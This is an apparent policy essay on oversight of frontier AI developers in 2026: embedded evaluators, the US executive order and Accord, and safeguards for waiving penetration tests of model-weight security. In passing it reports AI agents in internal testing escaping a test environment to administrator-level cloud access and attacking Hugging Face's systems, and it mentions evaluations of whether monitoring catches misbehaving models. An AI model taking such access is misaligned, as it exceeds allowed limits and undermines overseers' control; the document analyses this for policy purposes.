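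OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, explains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access is narrower than at Anthropic, because only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat.

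| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Internal information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | What each project needs, without internal chat |
| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories agreed in advance | Each group plans public reports; Apollo may explain the limits of its work |

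OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. His conclusion seems right based on the published terms. The pilot could expand, but a regulator should judge OpenAI by the access it has given so far.

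A dispute over firings at OpenAI makes those limits matter more. In October the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if employees think talking to an evaluator is dangerous, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the contract allows.

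Both companies chose their own evaluators and could let the arrangements end. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR can only publish its findings, though publication still gives it real power, especially when the company cannot veto it.

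As ITPro describes them, the four projects at OpenAI examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring and safety tests would catch models that do not. None of the projects tests whether a thief could reach the model weights, so the work of such evaluators, though useful, would not replace a developer's penetration test.

### What to expect under a waiver

If the developer with three clean years gets its waiver, its staff might see a warning and decide, with a release approaching, that the warning could wait. OpenAI's staff made that kind of decision in June, and nobody has shown that they acted in bad faith. This danger is likelier than the developer ceasing to care about security. Nothing in the developers' record suggests that it would, and companies in its position have spent heavily on protection without a law requiring it.

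An outside inspector could have found OpenAI's weakness just by asking which runs the company was monitoring and reading the past month's alarms. The inspection might not have prevented the attack, since the inspector could also have misjudged the June alarm, and METR's assessment a few months earlier did not stop it. But the inspector would have had no stake in a release, and the regulator would have known about the weakness before a victim did.

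Disclosure would probably be slower after a theft of weights. Hugging Face could detect the attack on its own computers and tell the public, but a developer whose weights are copied may be the only one able to notice.

The incidents also show that a test just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, but the timing supports its argument, because the agents attacked during internal testing. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the developer's annual penetration test is badly timed and that some testers should start earlier in development.

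It would be harder to conclude that the penetration test is unnecessary. None of these incidents involved a thief copying a developer's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about the risk of theft. But OpenAI's agents got from a test environment to administrator-level access in the company's cloud, and a human intruder who reached the same starting point might have got as far. A good penetration test would show a developer how far such an intruder could get.

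## Did US federal oversight in 2026 rest on trust in the developers?

US federal oversight in 2026 rested mostly on trust in the developers. No federal law required a frontier developer to pass a penetration test or to show a new model to the government before releasing it. Instead, the Trump administration asked developers to cooperate, first in an executive order in June and then in an accord that six companies signed in September. But it also pressured individual companies when it was worried about their models, and by the autumn the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several of them.

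### The order of 2 June

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) traces the order to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. A draft leaked in May, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations chosen to get a model early. The draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

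Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours before, telling reporters he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's head of AI policy in March but still advised Trump. Musk later wrote on X that he had talked to Trump only after the decision and had not known what was in the order.

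Trump signed a revised version on 2 June that kept the ban on mandatory licensing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

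*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes from the draft order: a shorter window and a consulting role for the commerce secretary. Some industry officials had wanted a window of just 14 days.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, although several news reports described it as a delay before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

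The evidence on who obtained the shorter window comes from unnamed sources. One told Axios that Sacks had secured it and had kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Axios also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pushed for the ban on licensing, but the ban was already in the May draft.

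AI companies had complained about the 90 days too, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. But executives at several of the largest firms told the administration it could not put off an order forever, and Trump approved the new version once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days. The industry had never been united, and Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support even for the 90-day version.

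### Trust in place of a rule

The administration relied on trust in the developers instead of a binding federal requirement. Under the June order, a developer could give the government five days' access to its next model, or none, without breaking a rule or needing permission. Officials therefore had no requirement to waive.

The administration could not lawfully have used this order to make the review compulsory. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, and expects that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme without one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which ended the requirement for every developer regardless of its record.

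The public can be worse off with no rule than with a waived one, because an official can reinstate a waived test the following year. Under a voluntary programme, no test is required, and the developer decides each time whether to take part.

The government did impose one binding restriction on named models. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including access by foreigners, and Fable 5 went offline for about three weeks. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, calls the grounds for a licence rule covering every foreign person "without precedent", and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the rule.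 Anthropic got relief by promising more security, so the withdrawal resembles the bargain offered to validated end users more than a waiver granted for a clean record.

The episode also showed other developers what could happen to them. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes export-control threats and negotiations with several agencies, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its next model. Mondaq (2026) suggests that the voluntary reviews may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

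The White House applied this pressure unevenly. It blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, Kahn reports, but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's wider programme for GPT-5.5. Tests by OpenAI and by the British government's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable. Officials may have had a good reason for the difference, but they published no criteria, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Outsiders therefore could not rule out a political motive.

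### The unpublished framework

The June order told agencies to work out the details of the voluntary reviews within 60 days. They finished on 1 August, and three days later the White House discussed the resulting framework with leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. The White House had still not published the framework by 9 September.

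The public knows about the reviews mainly from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the reviews would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption extends to Chinese models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The June order makes no such distinction, since its threshold depends on a model's hacking abilities. Strictly speaking, the government had decided which developers it would not ask to take part, rather than exempted them from a requirement.

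In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, and that the organisations complained that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

### The Accord and its deadlines

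On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI the same day. The accord has four layers of control, and the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. The administration and the companies set dates for the layers on 3 December, according to CNA (2026).

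| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
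| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that faults are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

An outside audit of every signatory would improve on self-attestation. OpenAI and Anthropic already had evaluators working inside the company, so the auditor deadline may change more at the other four signatories. But each company can pick its own auditor, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord specifies no single testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a report to the government or the public, so outsiders may be unable to tell a demanding audit from a lenient one.

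The Accord also does not address theft of model weights. Its controls concern what models do, so a developer could keep every promise in it without commissioning a penetration test.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) names its four leaders, who include director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

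Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work*, reports that the task force is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at their first meeting. The system would help prevent slow disclosure like that seen earlier in the year, as long as developers notice their own incidents and choose to report them.

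### Was the cut to 30 days regulatory capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a definite account of the public interest, which no statute provides here. The best substitute is the order's stated aim of hardening government and private computer systems. By that aim, the public needs enough time to find and repair the weaknesses that a new model could exploit. But promoting innovation is also one of the order's aims, so someone who cares more about speed could cite the same text to defend the shorter window.

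The next question is whether policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The cut clearly suited developers that wanted to release models sooner. It is harder to judge whether it harmed the public, because nobody has published evidence on how long the testing and repairs take. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) think the benefits of the 90-day window outweighed its drawbacks, but accept that reasonable people can disagree.

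They also doubt that the government has enough staff to review so many models, since developers had recently released six in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models to review at once under a full 90-day window and about two under a 30-day one, but the same testers would have the same number of working hours for each model either way. If the number of staff is what limits testing, the longer window mainly gives software makers more time to repair what the testers find. Those repairs matter, but some could continue after the 30 days, while only trusted partners have the model.

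A shorter window may also persuade more developers to take part. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. If he is right, the government gains more by asking for 30 days than by asking for 90 and being refused. But developers might also have accepted 60, and the public accounts don't show whether anyone tried to find out.

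The evidence that industry caused the change is better. Companies and Sacks objected to 90 days, and the administration settled on a number that enough of the industry would accept. Trump's own dislike of regulation may explain part of the result, and Sacks is hard to classify simply as industry because he was an investor who also advised the president. But lobbying plausibly caused an appreciable part of the cut.

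Carpenter and Moss also require intent. Sacks's stated reasons were that reviews would slow American companies and help China, and no published evidence shows that he or the companies privately expected the public to be less safe. The record therefore establishes successful lobbying for a change that suited developers, but not capture, because neither harm to the public nor intent has been proven.

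### Was the open-weight exemption regulatory capture?

The public has a strong interest in having a dangerous open-weight model tested before its release, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The developer of a closed model can still add safeguards or withdraw it after release.

The protection lost through the exemption depends on how capable open models are. The NSA's threshold would exclude weak models anyway, so the exemption affects only open models that would cross it. Dahlkamp and colleagues say open models did not yet match the best American ones in August, so the immediate loss of protection may have been small. It would grow if open models caught up while the exemption remained in force.

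Defenders argue that the two kinds of model need different treatment. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli points out that users can modify an open model into thousands of variants, so a test of the original could soon be out of date. He adds that reviews would burden small American developers more than large ones. The variants mean that one test is not enough, but they are a weak reason to skip the only test possible before publication. A more practical defence is that Washington cannot easily make a Chinese company submit a model, but government testers can download the weights as soon as they are published.

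The weakest part of the case for regulatory capture is the evidence that companies influenced the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others in Silicon Valley had publicly opposed restrictions on open models, but none of the reports shows that a company asked for this exemption or that its request succeeded. The decision also hurt some of the firms with the best access to the White House, because their closed models face reviews that Chinese competitors avoid. The Straits Times calls the decision a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

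The exemption may be a mistake, but the public evidence does not show that industry caused it. The administration had its own reasons, including a wish to support American open-source AI. It was also less than two months from a summit with China's president, though no source links the exemption to that meeting. The framework might explain the government's reasons, which is another argument for publishing it.

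### Speed, flexibility and secrecy

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the voluntary approach by saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of getting through the process. Fixed technical thresholds go out of date quickly, as California's proposed limit on training compute did. But a law can require a test and let an agency update the test's contents, so the need for flexibility alone does not justify making the test optional.

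The case for classifying the benchmarks is stronger. Published hacking tests could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them or to stay just below the threshold. According to Semafor, the reviews also give the government a head start on new capabilities for cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private.

*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes an objection that most developers' staff lack security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the model they are training is covered. Even Oktenli wants the administration to publish the categories of capability that trigger a review. The NSA could keep the test questions secret while the White House published who may be reviewed, how long a review takes and what happens afterwards.

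Secrecy also favours incumbents, because companies that have seen the framework can plan their releases around it while a newcomer has to guess. Just Security warns that the June order could let leading firms, together with the government, decide who gets early access to the most capable models. A company shut out of that group would have no published criteria to meet and, under the order's terms, no enforceable right to challenge the decision.

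The lack of enforcement is the hardest objection to answer. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but a company that misses the deadline for hiring an auditor faces no stated penalty. Biden had also obtained voluntary pledges in 2023. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep those pledges, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). There was evidence of progress on several of the pledges, so voluntary promises can still be useful. The Accord's signatories have said they will carry out its controls whether or not a law requires them, and that it may make sense to turn the controls into law over time.

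Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body might attract the technical staff that the government lacks. But it would give AI companies a significant say over their own reviews, so it would need strong protection against capture.

### The trade commission's investigation

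The FTC investigation is the clearest sign that federal oversight did not rest on trust alone. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the commission is examining several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The law firm expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. METR's investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, depended on the company for access.

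Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors, which is Stigler's worry about barriers to entry. Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he called Anthropic's safety advocacy a "regulatory capture strategy", according to the law firm Jones Walker. But a claim that regulatory capture led to strict rules needs as much proof as a claim that it led to lenient ones.

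Avoiding binding rules also does not remove the barriers that protect large developers from smaller competitors. Six companies have agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. If customers or officials came to expect those standards, a small developer would have to meet requirements that its largest competitors had written.

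The commission's powers are also poorly suited to preventing the theft of model weights. It can investigate whether a company misled people about its security, and a signatory that advertised an audit that never happened might face a deception claim. But such an investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't require a developer to let anyone test its defences before the next release.

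## What conditions keep a waiver from weakening public protection?

If Congress required penetration tests for frontier developers, it would also have to decide when an official could waive one. It could start from the waiver language in American nuclear law, but that language lacks several safeguards, most of which already exist in other industries' rules or in recent proposals for AI.

### The nuclear regulator's test

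The NRC, the regulator in the Davis-Besse case, can grant exemptions from its reactor rules under section 50.12 of its regulations, which eCFR's *Specific exemptions* reproduces. An exemption must be lawful, must not present "an undue risk to the public health and safety", and must be consistent with national defence and security. The commission also won't consider one unless at least one of six special circumstances exists:

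- The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
- Applying the rule in this case would not serve its purpose, or isn't necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would cause undue hardship, or cost far more than the NRC expected or than similar firms pay.
- The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
- The relief is temporary and the firm has tried in good faith to comply.
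- Some other important circumstance, which the NRC did not consider when it adopted the rule, puts the exemption in the public interest.

A good record is not on the list. The closest item is good-faith effort, which counts only towards temporary relief.

If the NRC looked only at safety, a firm with strong safeguards could ask for an exemption from any rule it found inconvenient. The NRC also requires special circumstances, so the firm must explain what is wrong with applying the rule to its case. Even if the firm proves real hardship, the NRC will refuse an exemption that would be unsafe.

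The NRC has looser versions of the same clause. The NRC's *Specific exemptions* for rules on guarding classified information joins the safety test and the special circumstances with "or". Read literally, this wording lets the agency exempt a firm because two rules conflict, without finding that the exemption is safe. The NRC's *Specific exemptions* for shipments of radioactive material keeps a safety test but does not require special circumstances. Anyone who borrows from nuclear law for AI should check which version they are copying.

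Section 50.12 also doesn't require anything to replace the protection that the NRC lifts, and it doesn't itself oblige the agency to publish reasons or hear objections. Because it bans only "undue" risk, it allows some increase in risk. That may be acceptable for a pump with two backups, but it is harder to accept for a file, because a thief needs to copy it only once.

### Requirements that no official should waive

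An official who grants a waiver can usually withdraw it if it turns out badly. But withdrawal can't undo permanent harm, and it comes too late if nobody can detect the harm while the waiver lasts. Both problems apply to the theft of model weights.

The law should bar officials from waiving a few duties: protecting the model weights, recording who has had access to them, containing dangerous tests, reporting incidents, and undergoing some independent test before release. Access records are included because investigators may have no other way to discover a theft. Officials could still waive rules about the format of a report, the deadline for staff training, or the method of a test, since mistakes about these are easier to correct.

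Congress could protect this core by writing it into the statute and leaving the details to an agency. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal regulator published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes a similar approach. Under this plan, the regulator could add categories of risk that developers must address but could not remove the ones in the statute. It could relax technical measures as safety research advanced, but could not reduce the margin of safety the public already had.

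An absolute security duty can backfire in an emergency. If intruders have taken over the system that records access to the model weights, the developer may need to switch it off at once. The law could allow that for a few hours and require the developer to report it the same day. Officials would not need the power to waive the duty in advance.

### Something as good in its place

Section 50.12 requires a compensating safety benefit in only one of its special circumstances, and a firm can rely on a different one. A rule for AI should require equivalent protection for every waiver.

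The former US rules for high-risk chemical plants came close to this. They set 18 security objectives, and a plant that could not meet one in the usual way could use other measures that achieved the same result. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. A fence around an open campus may make little sense, but the university can control who enters the building.

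Mitch and colleagues concede that judging whether security is sufficient is subjective, and a developer will usually know more than the official about whether its alternative works. The developer should therefore have to prove that it works, and the alternative should be the same kind of measure as the one it replaces. A guarded door can replace a fence, for example, but extra guards at a data centre can't replace a test of network security. The guards might make the weights safer, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether an intruder could reach the weights over the network.

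### Checks that no status removes

Security can slip once checks stop, so every developer should face some chance of an unannounced inspection, whatever its record. The US health department relies partly on unannounced random audits under HIPAA, because the law covers more than a million organisations, too many to visit routinely.

Random selection makes less sense for ten developers than for a million clinics, because a regulator could visit all ten. Also, if each developer had a one-in-three chance of a surprise inspection each year, about 30 percent would go three years without one. A better rule would combine surprise visits with a maximum interval between thorough tests.

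A developer's record can still affect how often inspectors visit, as long as it only adds visits to the minimum. In the regime that Mitch and colleagues sketched, the model's risk would set the initial frequency of inspections, and repeated incidents could increase it.

ARI would also have the government permanently carry out a share of all examinations, even if private examiners became good at the work. This would keep government testers in practice, so a waiver could end without a long wait for the agency to rebuild its skills.

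### An end date that restores the rule

A waiver granted for one model can end up covering later models unnoticed if it has no end date. Under section 50.12, temporary relief is one of the grounds for an exemption, and a rule for AI could make every waiver temporary.

When a waiver expires, the security requirement applies again without anyone having to act, but if the law behind the requirement expires, the public loses that protection until Congress restores it. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical-plant rules lapse in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce them. ARI's whole regime would likewise end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, although reviews would come first.

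To stop officials from renewing waivers out of habit, the law could forbid renewal unless someone independent has gathered new evidence since the waiver began. A waiver should also end when the facts behind it change. If a developer moves its model weights to a new data centre in March, a waiver based on tests of the old one should end then, even if it was due to run until December.

### Automatic loss after an incident

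It is safer for the law to end a waiver automatically after a break-in than to let a regulator decide, because the regulator will come under pressure to wait for more facts. Similarly, a contractor with a conditional pass from the Pentagon loses that status if it doesn't correct its faults within 180 days.

But automatic loss of the waiver after an incident gives a developer a reason to hide the incident. Suppose that losing the waiver would delay a release by six weeks, and that a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. A developer that cared only about delay would report the incident only if the penalty for hiding it was worse than a 30-week delay.

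The law should therefore treat prompt and late disclosure very differently. A developer that reported an incident within 72 hours, the deadline Mitch and colleagues suggest for serious ones, would return to the ordinary rules but could reapply once outside testers had examined the damage. A developer that reported late would lose its waiver for several years and pay a heavy fine. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Returning to the ordinary rules is not formally a penalty, but a developer planning a release next week would probably see it as one, so some temptation to hide incidents would remain.

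### Reasons in public, details in an annex

If a regulator grants a waiver without giving reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the waiver was justified or a favour. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, criticises the administration for lifting export restrictions on Anthropic's models without explaining why or saying what had made the models safe.

The public notice should name the developer, the requirement, the special circumstance, the substitute and the expiry date. A confidential annex can hold network plans, test results and anything else that would help an intruder. The federal memo on agencies' own use of AI already requires agencies to publish their waivers with a justification. ARI's plan similarly combines confidential filings on how far AI has automated a developer's research with public summaries of the part about safety and oversight.

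Even a short public notice can be dangerous, because intruders could learn from it which developer has skipped which test. The regulator could delay publishing the notice until the substitute test was over and the developer had fixed any vulnerabilities, but only up to a set deadline. During the delay, an inspector general or a congressional committee should be able to read the whole file.

### Who decides, and who can object

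Someone other than the official who deals with a developer every week should decide on its waivers, because that official may grow too close to the developer. Section 50.12 has a small version of this safeguard. If a firm relies only on the last, open-ended circumstance, the agency's head of staff operations must consult the commissioners before granting the exemption. Mitch and colleagues would create a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to oversee major enforcement decisions. That board could also decide on waivers.

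A distant board knows less than the inspectors and may be easier to impress with a polished application. It should therefore receive the inspectors' written recommendation unedited and publish its reasons if it overrules them.

Separating the two roles doesn't help if the whole agency has grown too close to the industry. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite observed that a long, close relationship between a regulator and a firm makes both cooperation and capture easier. Rotating inspectors or removing their discretion reduces the risk of capture but also sacrifices some cooperation. Their alternative is tripartism, which brings in a public-interest group as a third party. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations and has the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

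Some American laws already give third parties a role in enforcement. Workplace-safety law lets a workers' representative accompany an inspector, and several environmental laws let citizens sue polluters. A frontier developer's security is harder to open to outside scrutiny, because each extra person who knows its weak points could leak them. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can partly address a similar problem by appointing outsiders with security clearances to argue against the government in secret cases. An advocate with a clearance could likewise read the annex to a waiver and ask the board to reconsider.

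The advocate might also be captured, or might oppose every waiver on principle. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the role. Rival developers should be able to submit evidence, but they are poor candidates for the role because they gain from one another's delays.

### The same test for every applicant

Without a common standard, the government can treat developers unevenly, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Sexton, officials restricted Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told people in the administration who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. He asks whether a similar report about GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar restriction.

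Under section 50.12, any interested person can apply for a waiver, and one measure of excessive cost is what similar firms pay. A regulator for AI could publish one set of criteria and explain any departure from its earlier decisions.

Even if every developer takes the same test, it favours established firms if it rewards long records. The criteria should therefore depend as far as possible on what a developer can prove today, such as how well its system is isolated, as shown by testers' recent attacks on it. Past tests would still count as evidence about equipment that hasn't changed, but a developer would get no credit just for having operated longer.

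### When the fixed rule is the dangerous one

Refusing a waiver can also be unsafe. For years, many organisations made employees change their passwords every few months. In 2017 the US standards agency, NIST, advised against this, partly because people responded by choosing weaker passwords. A firm that followed the old rule could have been less secure than one with permission to ignore it.

Frontier AI changes faster than office passwords, so rules for it will probably go wrong more often. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under detailed rules may meet every requirement and assume they are secure. A security manager, however, liked the detailed rules for classified work because they were easy to understand. Flexible rules give firms more room to use better methods, but also to underinvest.

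This is a strong argument for a waiver power, and section 50.12 addresses it by allowing an exemption when applying a rule would not serve the rule's purpose. But if a second developer qualifies for the same waiver on the same grounds, the regulator should start changing the rule for everyone.

Meeting these conditions could also take too long in an emergency. If hospitals were under attack and needed a new model to defend them, a board might not have time to hear an advocate. The law could allow an emergency waiver for a few days while the board completed the full procedure, much as Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets police use a system first and ask for permission afterwards. A waiver on a minor matter, such as the format of a report, would need only a published notice and an end date.

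### Who should examine the developer?

All these conditions require someone competent and independent to examine the developer. A government agency is the obvious candidate, since it can handle classified information and answers to elected officials. But Sexton says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has a budget of $15 million and needs at least $100 million a year. He also worries that agencies are slow and that the White House could use control over releases for purposes other than safety.

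*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes licensed private regulators instead. The government would set the required results, and each developer would have to hire a private regulator to achieve them. These regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would audit them and revoke the licences of those that failed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.

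Hadfield and Clark's proposal works best when the government can count failures. In one of their examples, officials track accident rates for self-driving cars. No comparable figure exists for stolen model weights, because a theft may go unnoticed for years. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could test some private regulators' methods by trying to break into the systems they oversee. To do this for frontier AI, the government would still need skilled penetration testers.

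The market would also be small. If three private regulators shared ten developers, each would have three or four clients, and losing one could cost it a quarter or a third of its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition needs a market large enough to support several regulators.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making private oversight voluntary. A developer that passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, an arrangement similar to the one in the first version of California's SB 813. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would end protection for all of that auditor's clients at once.

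That threat gives each client a reason to want a strict examiner. But if one examiner served half the industry, officials might hesitate to expose five developers to lawsuits because of one developer's failure. Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument. ARI, by contrast, would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination.

### How a paid certifier can fail

A law can also simply require audits, as Illinois's SB 315 will from 2028. An audit's usefulness depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, as the credit-rating agencies showed before the 2008 financial crisis.

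Credit rating agencies judged how likely bonds were to be repaid, and the banks that sold the bonds paid for the ratings. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. Regulators also wrote ratings into their own rules, such as those on how much capital a bank needed, so highly rated bonds faced less strict requirements. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year, 83 percent were later downgraded.

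Besides the fees, another cause was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake an honest auditor can make. But an agency that questioned its models risked losing customers to one that didn't. AI auditors could face the same pressure, and Sexton warns that auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps.

Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more reliable. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Security tests are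 harder to recheck than pollution readings, because a second tester may find an attack route that an honest first tester missed.

ARI's plan includes several of these remedies. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. Auditors would rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the plan's final phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

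Hadfield and Clark's criticism of existing standards bodies is a useful test for the one Google DeepMind has proposed. They point out that most of the experts on these bodies' committees work for companies that will use the standards, and that the public often has to pay to read them. They spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards and could not share the copies.

They also accept that engineers can set standards when everyone agrees on the goal, as with steam boilers that must not explode. Everyone likewise agrees that model weights should not be stolen, so an industry body might write a good penetration test. But the government should still decide whether to excuse a developer from the test, because that decision means weighing public risk against a faster release.

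| Proposal | Who examines developers | What passing brings | Check on the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch and colleagues | Government staff, including penetration testers | Good standing under the law | Board confirmed by the Senate |
| ARI | Government at first, accredited firms later | Credit towards equivalent state rules, but no immunity | Central fund, rotation and permanent government examinations |
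| Sexton | Federal agency or licensed auditors | Clearance to release the model | Evaluations as public as practicable |
| Hadfield and Clark | Licensed private regulators | Compliance with a duty to hire one | Government audits of results |
| Ball | Licensed private bodies, if the developer opts in | Protection from some lawsuits | Loss of licence, which affects every client |

For the few developers at the frontier, ARI's starting point seems safest. Government examiners would do the work first, and private firms would join only after showing they could do it. If Congress doesn't pay for enough examiners, the regulator should grant fewer waivers, because it will be less able to tell when one has gone wrong.

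### A decision on the penetration test

Under these conditions, the board cannot let a developer with a clean three-year record release a new model without this year's penetration test, because the law requires some independent testing before release that cannot be waived.

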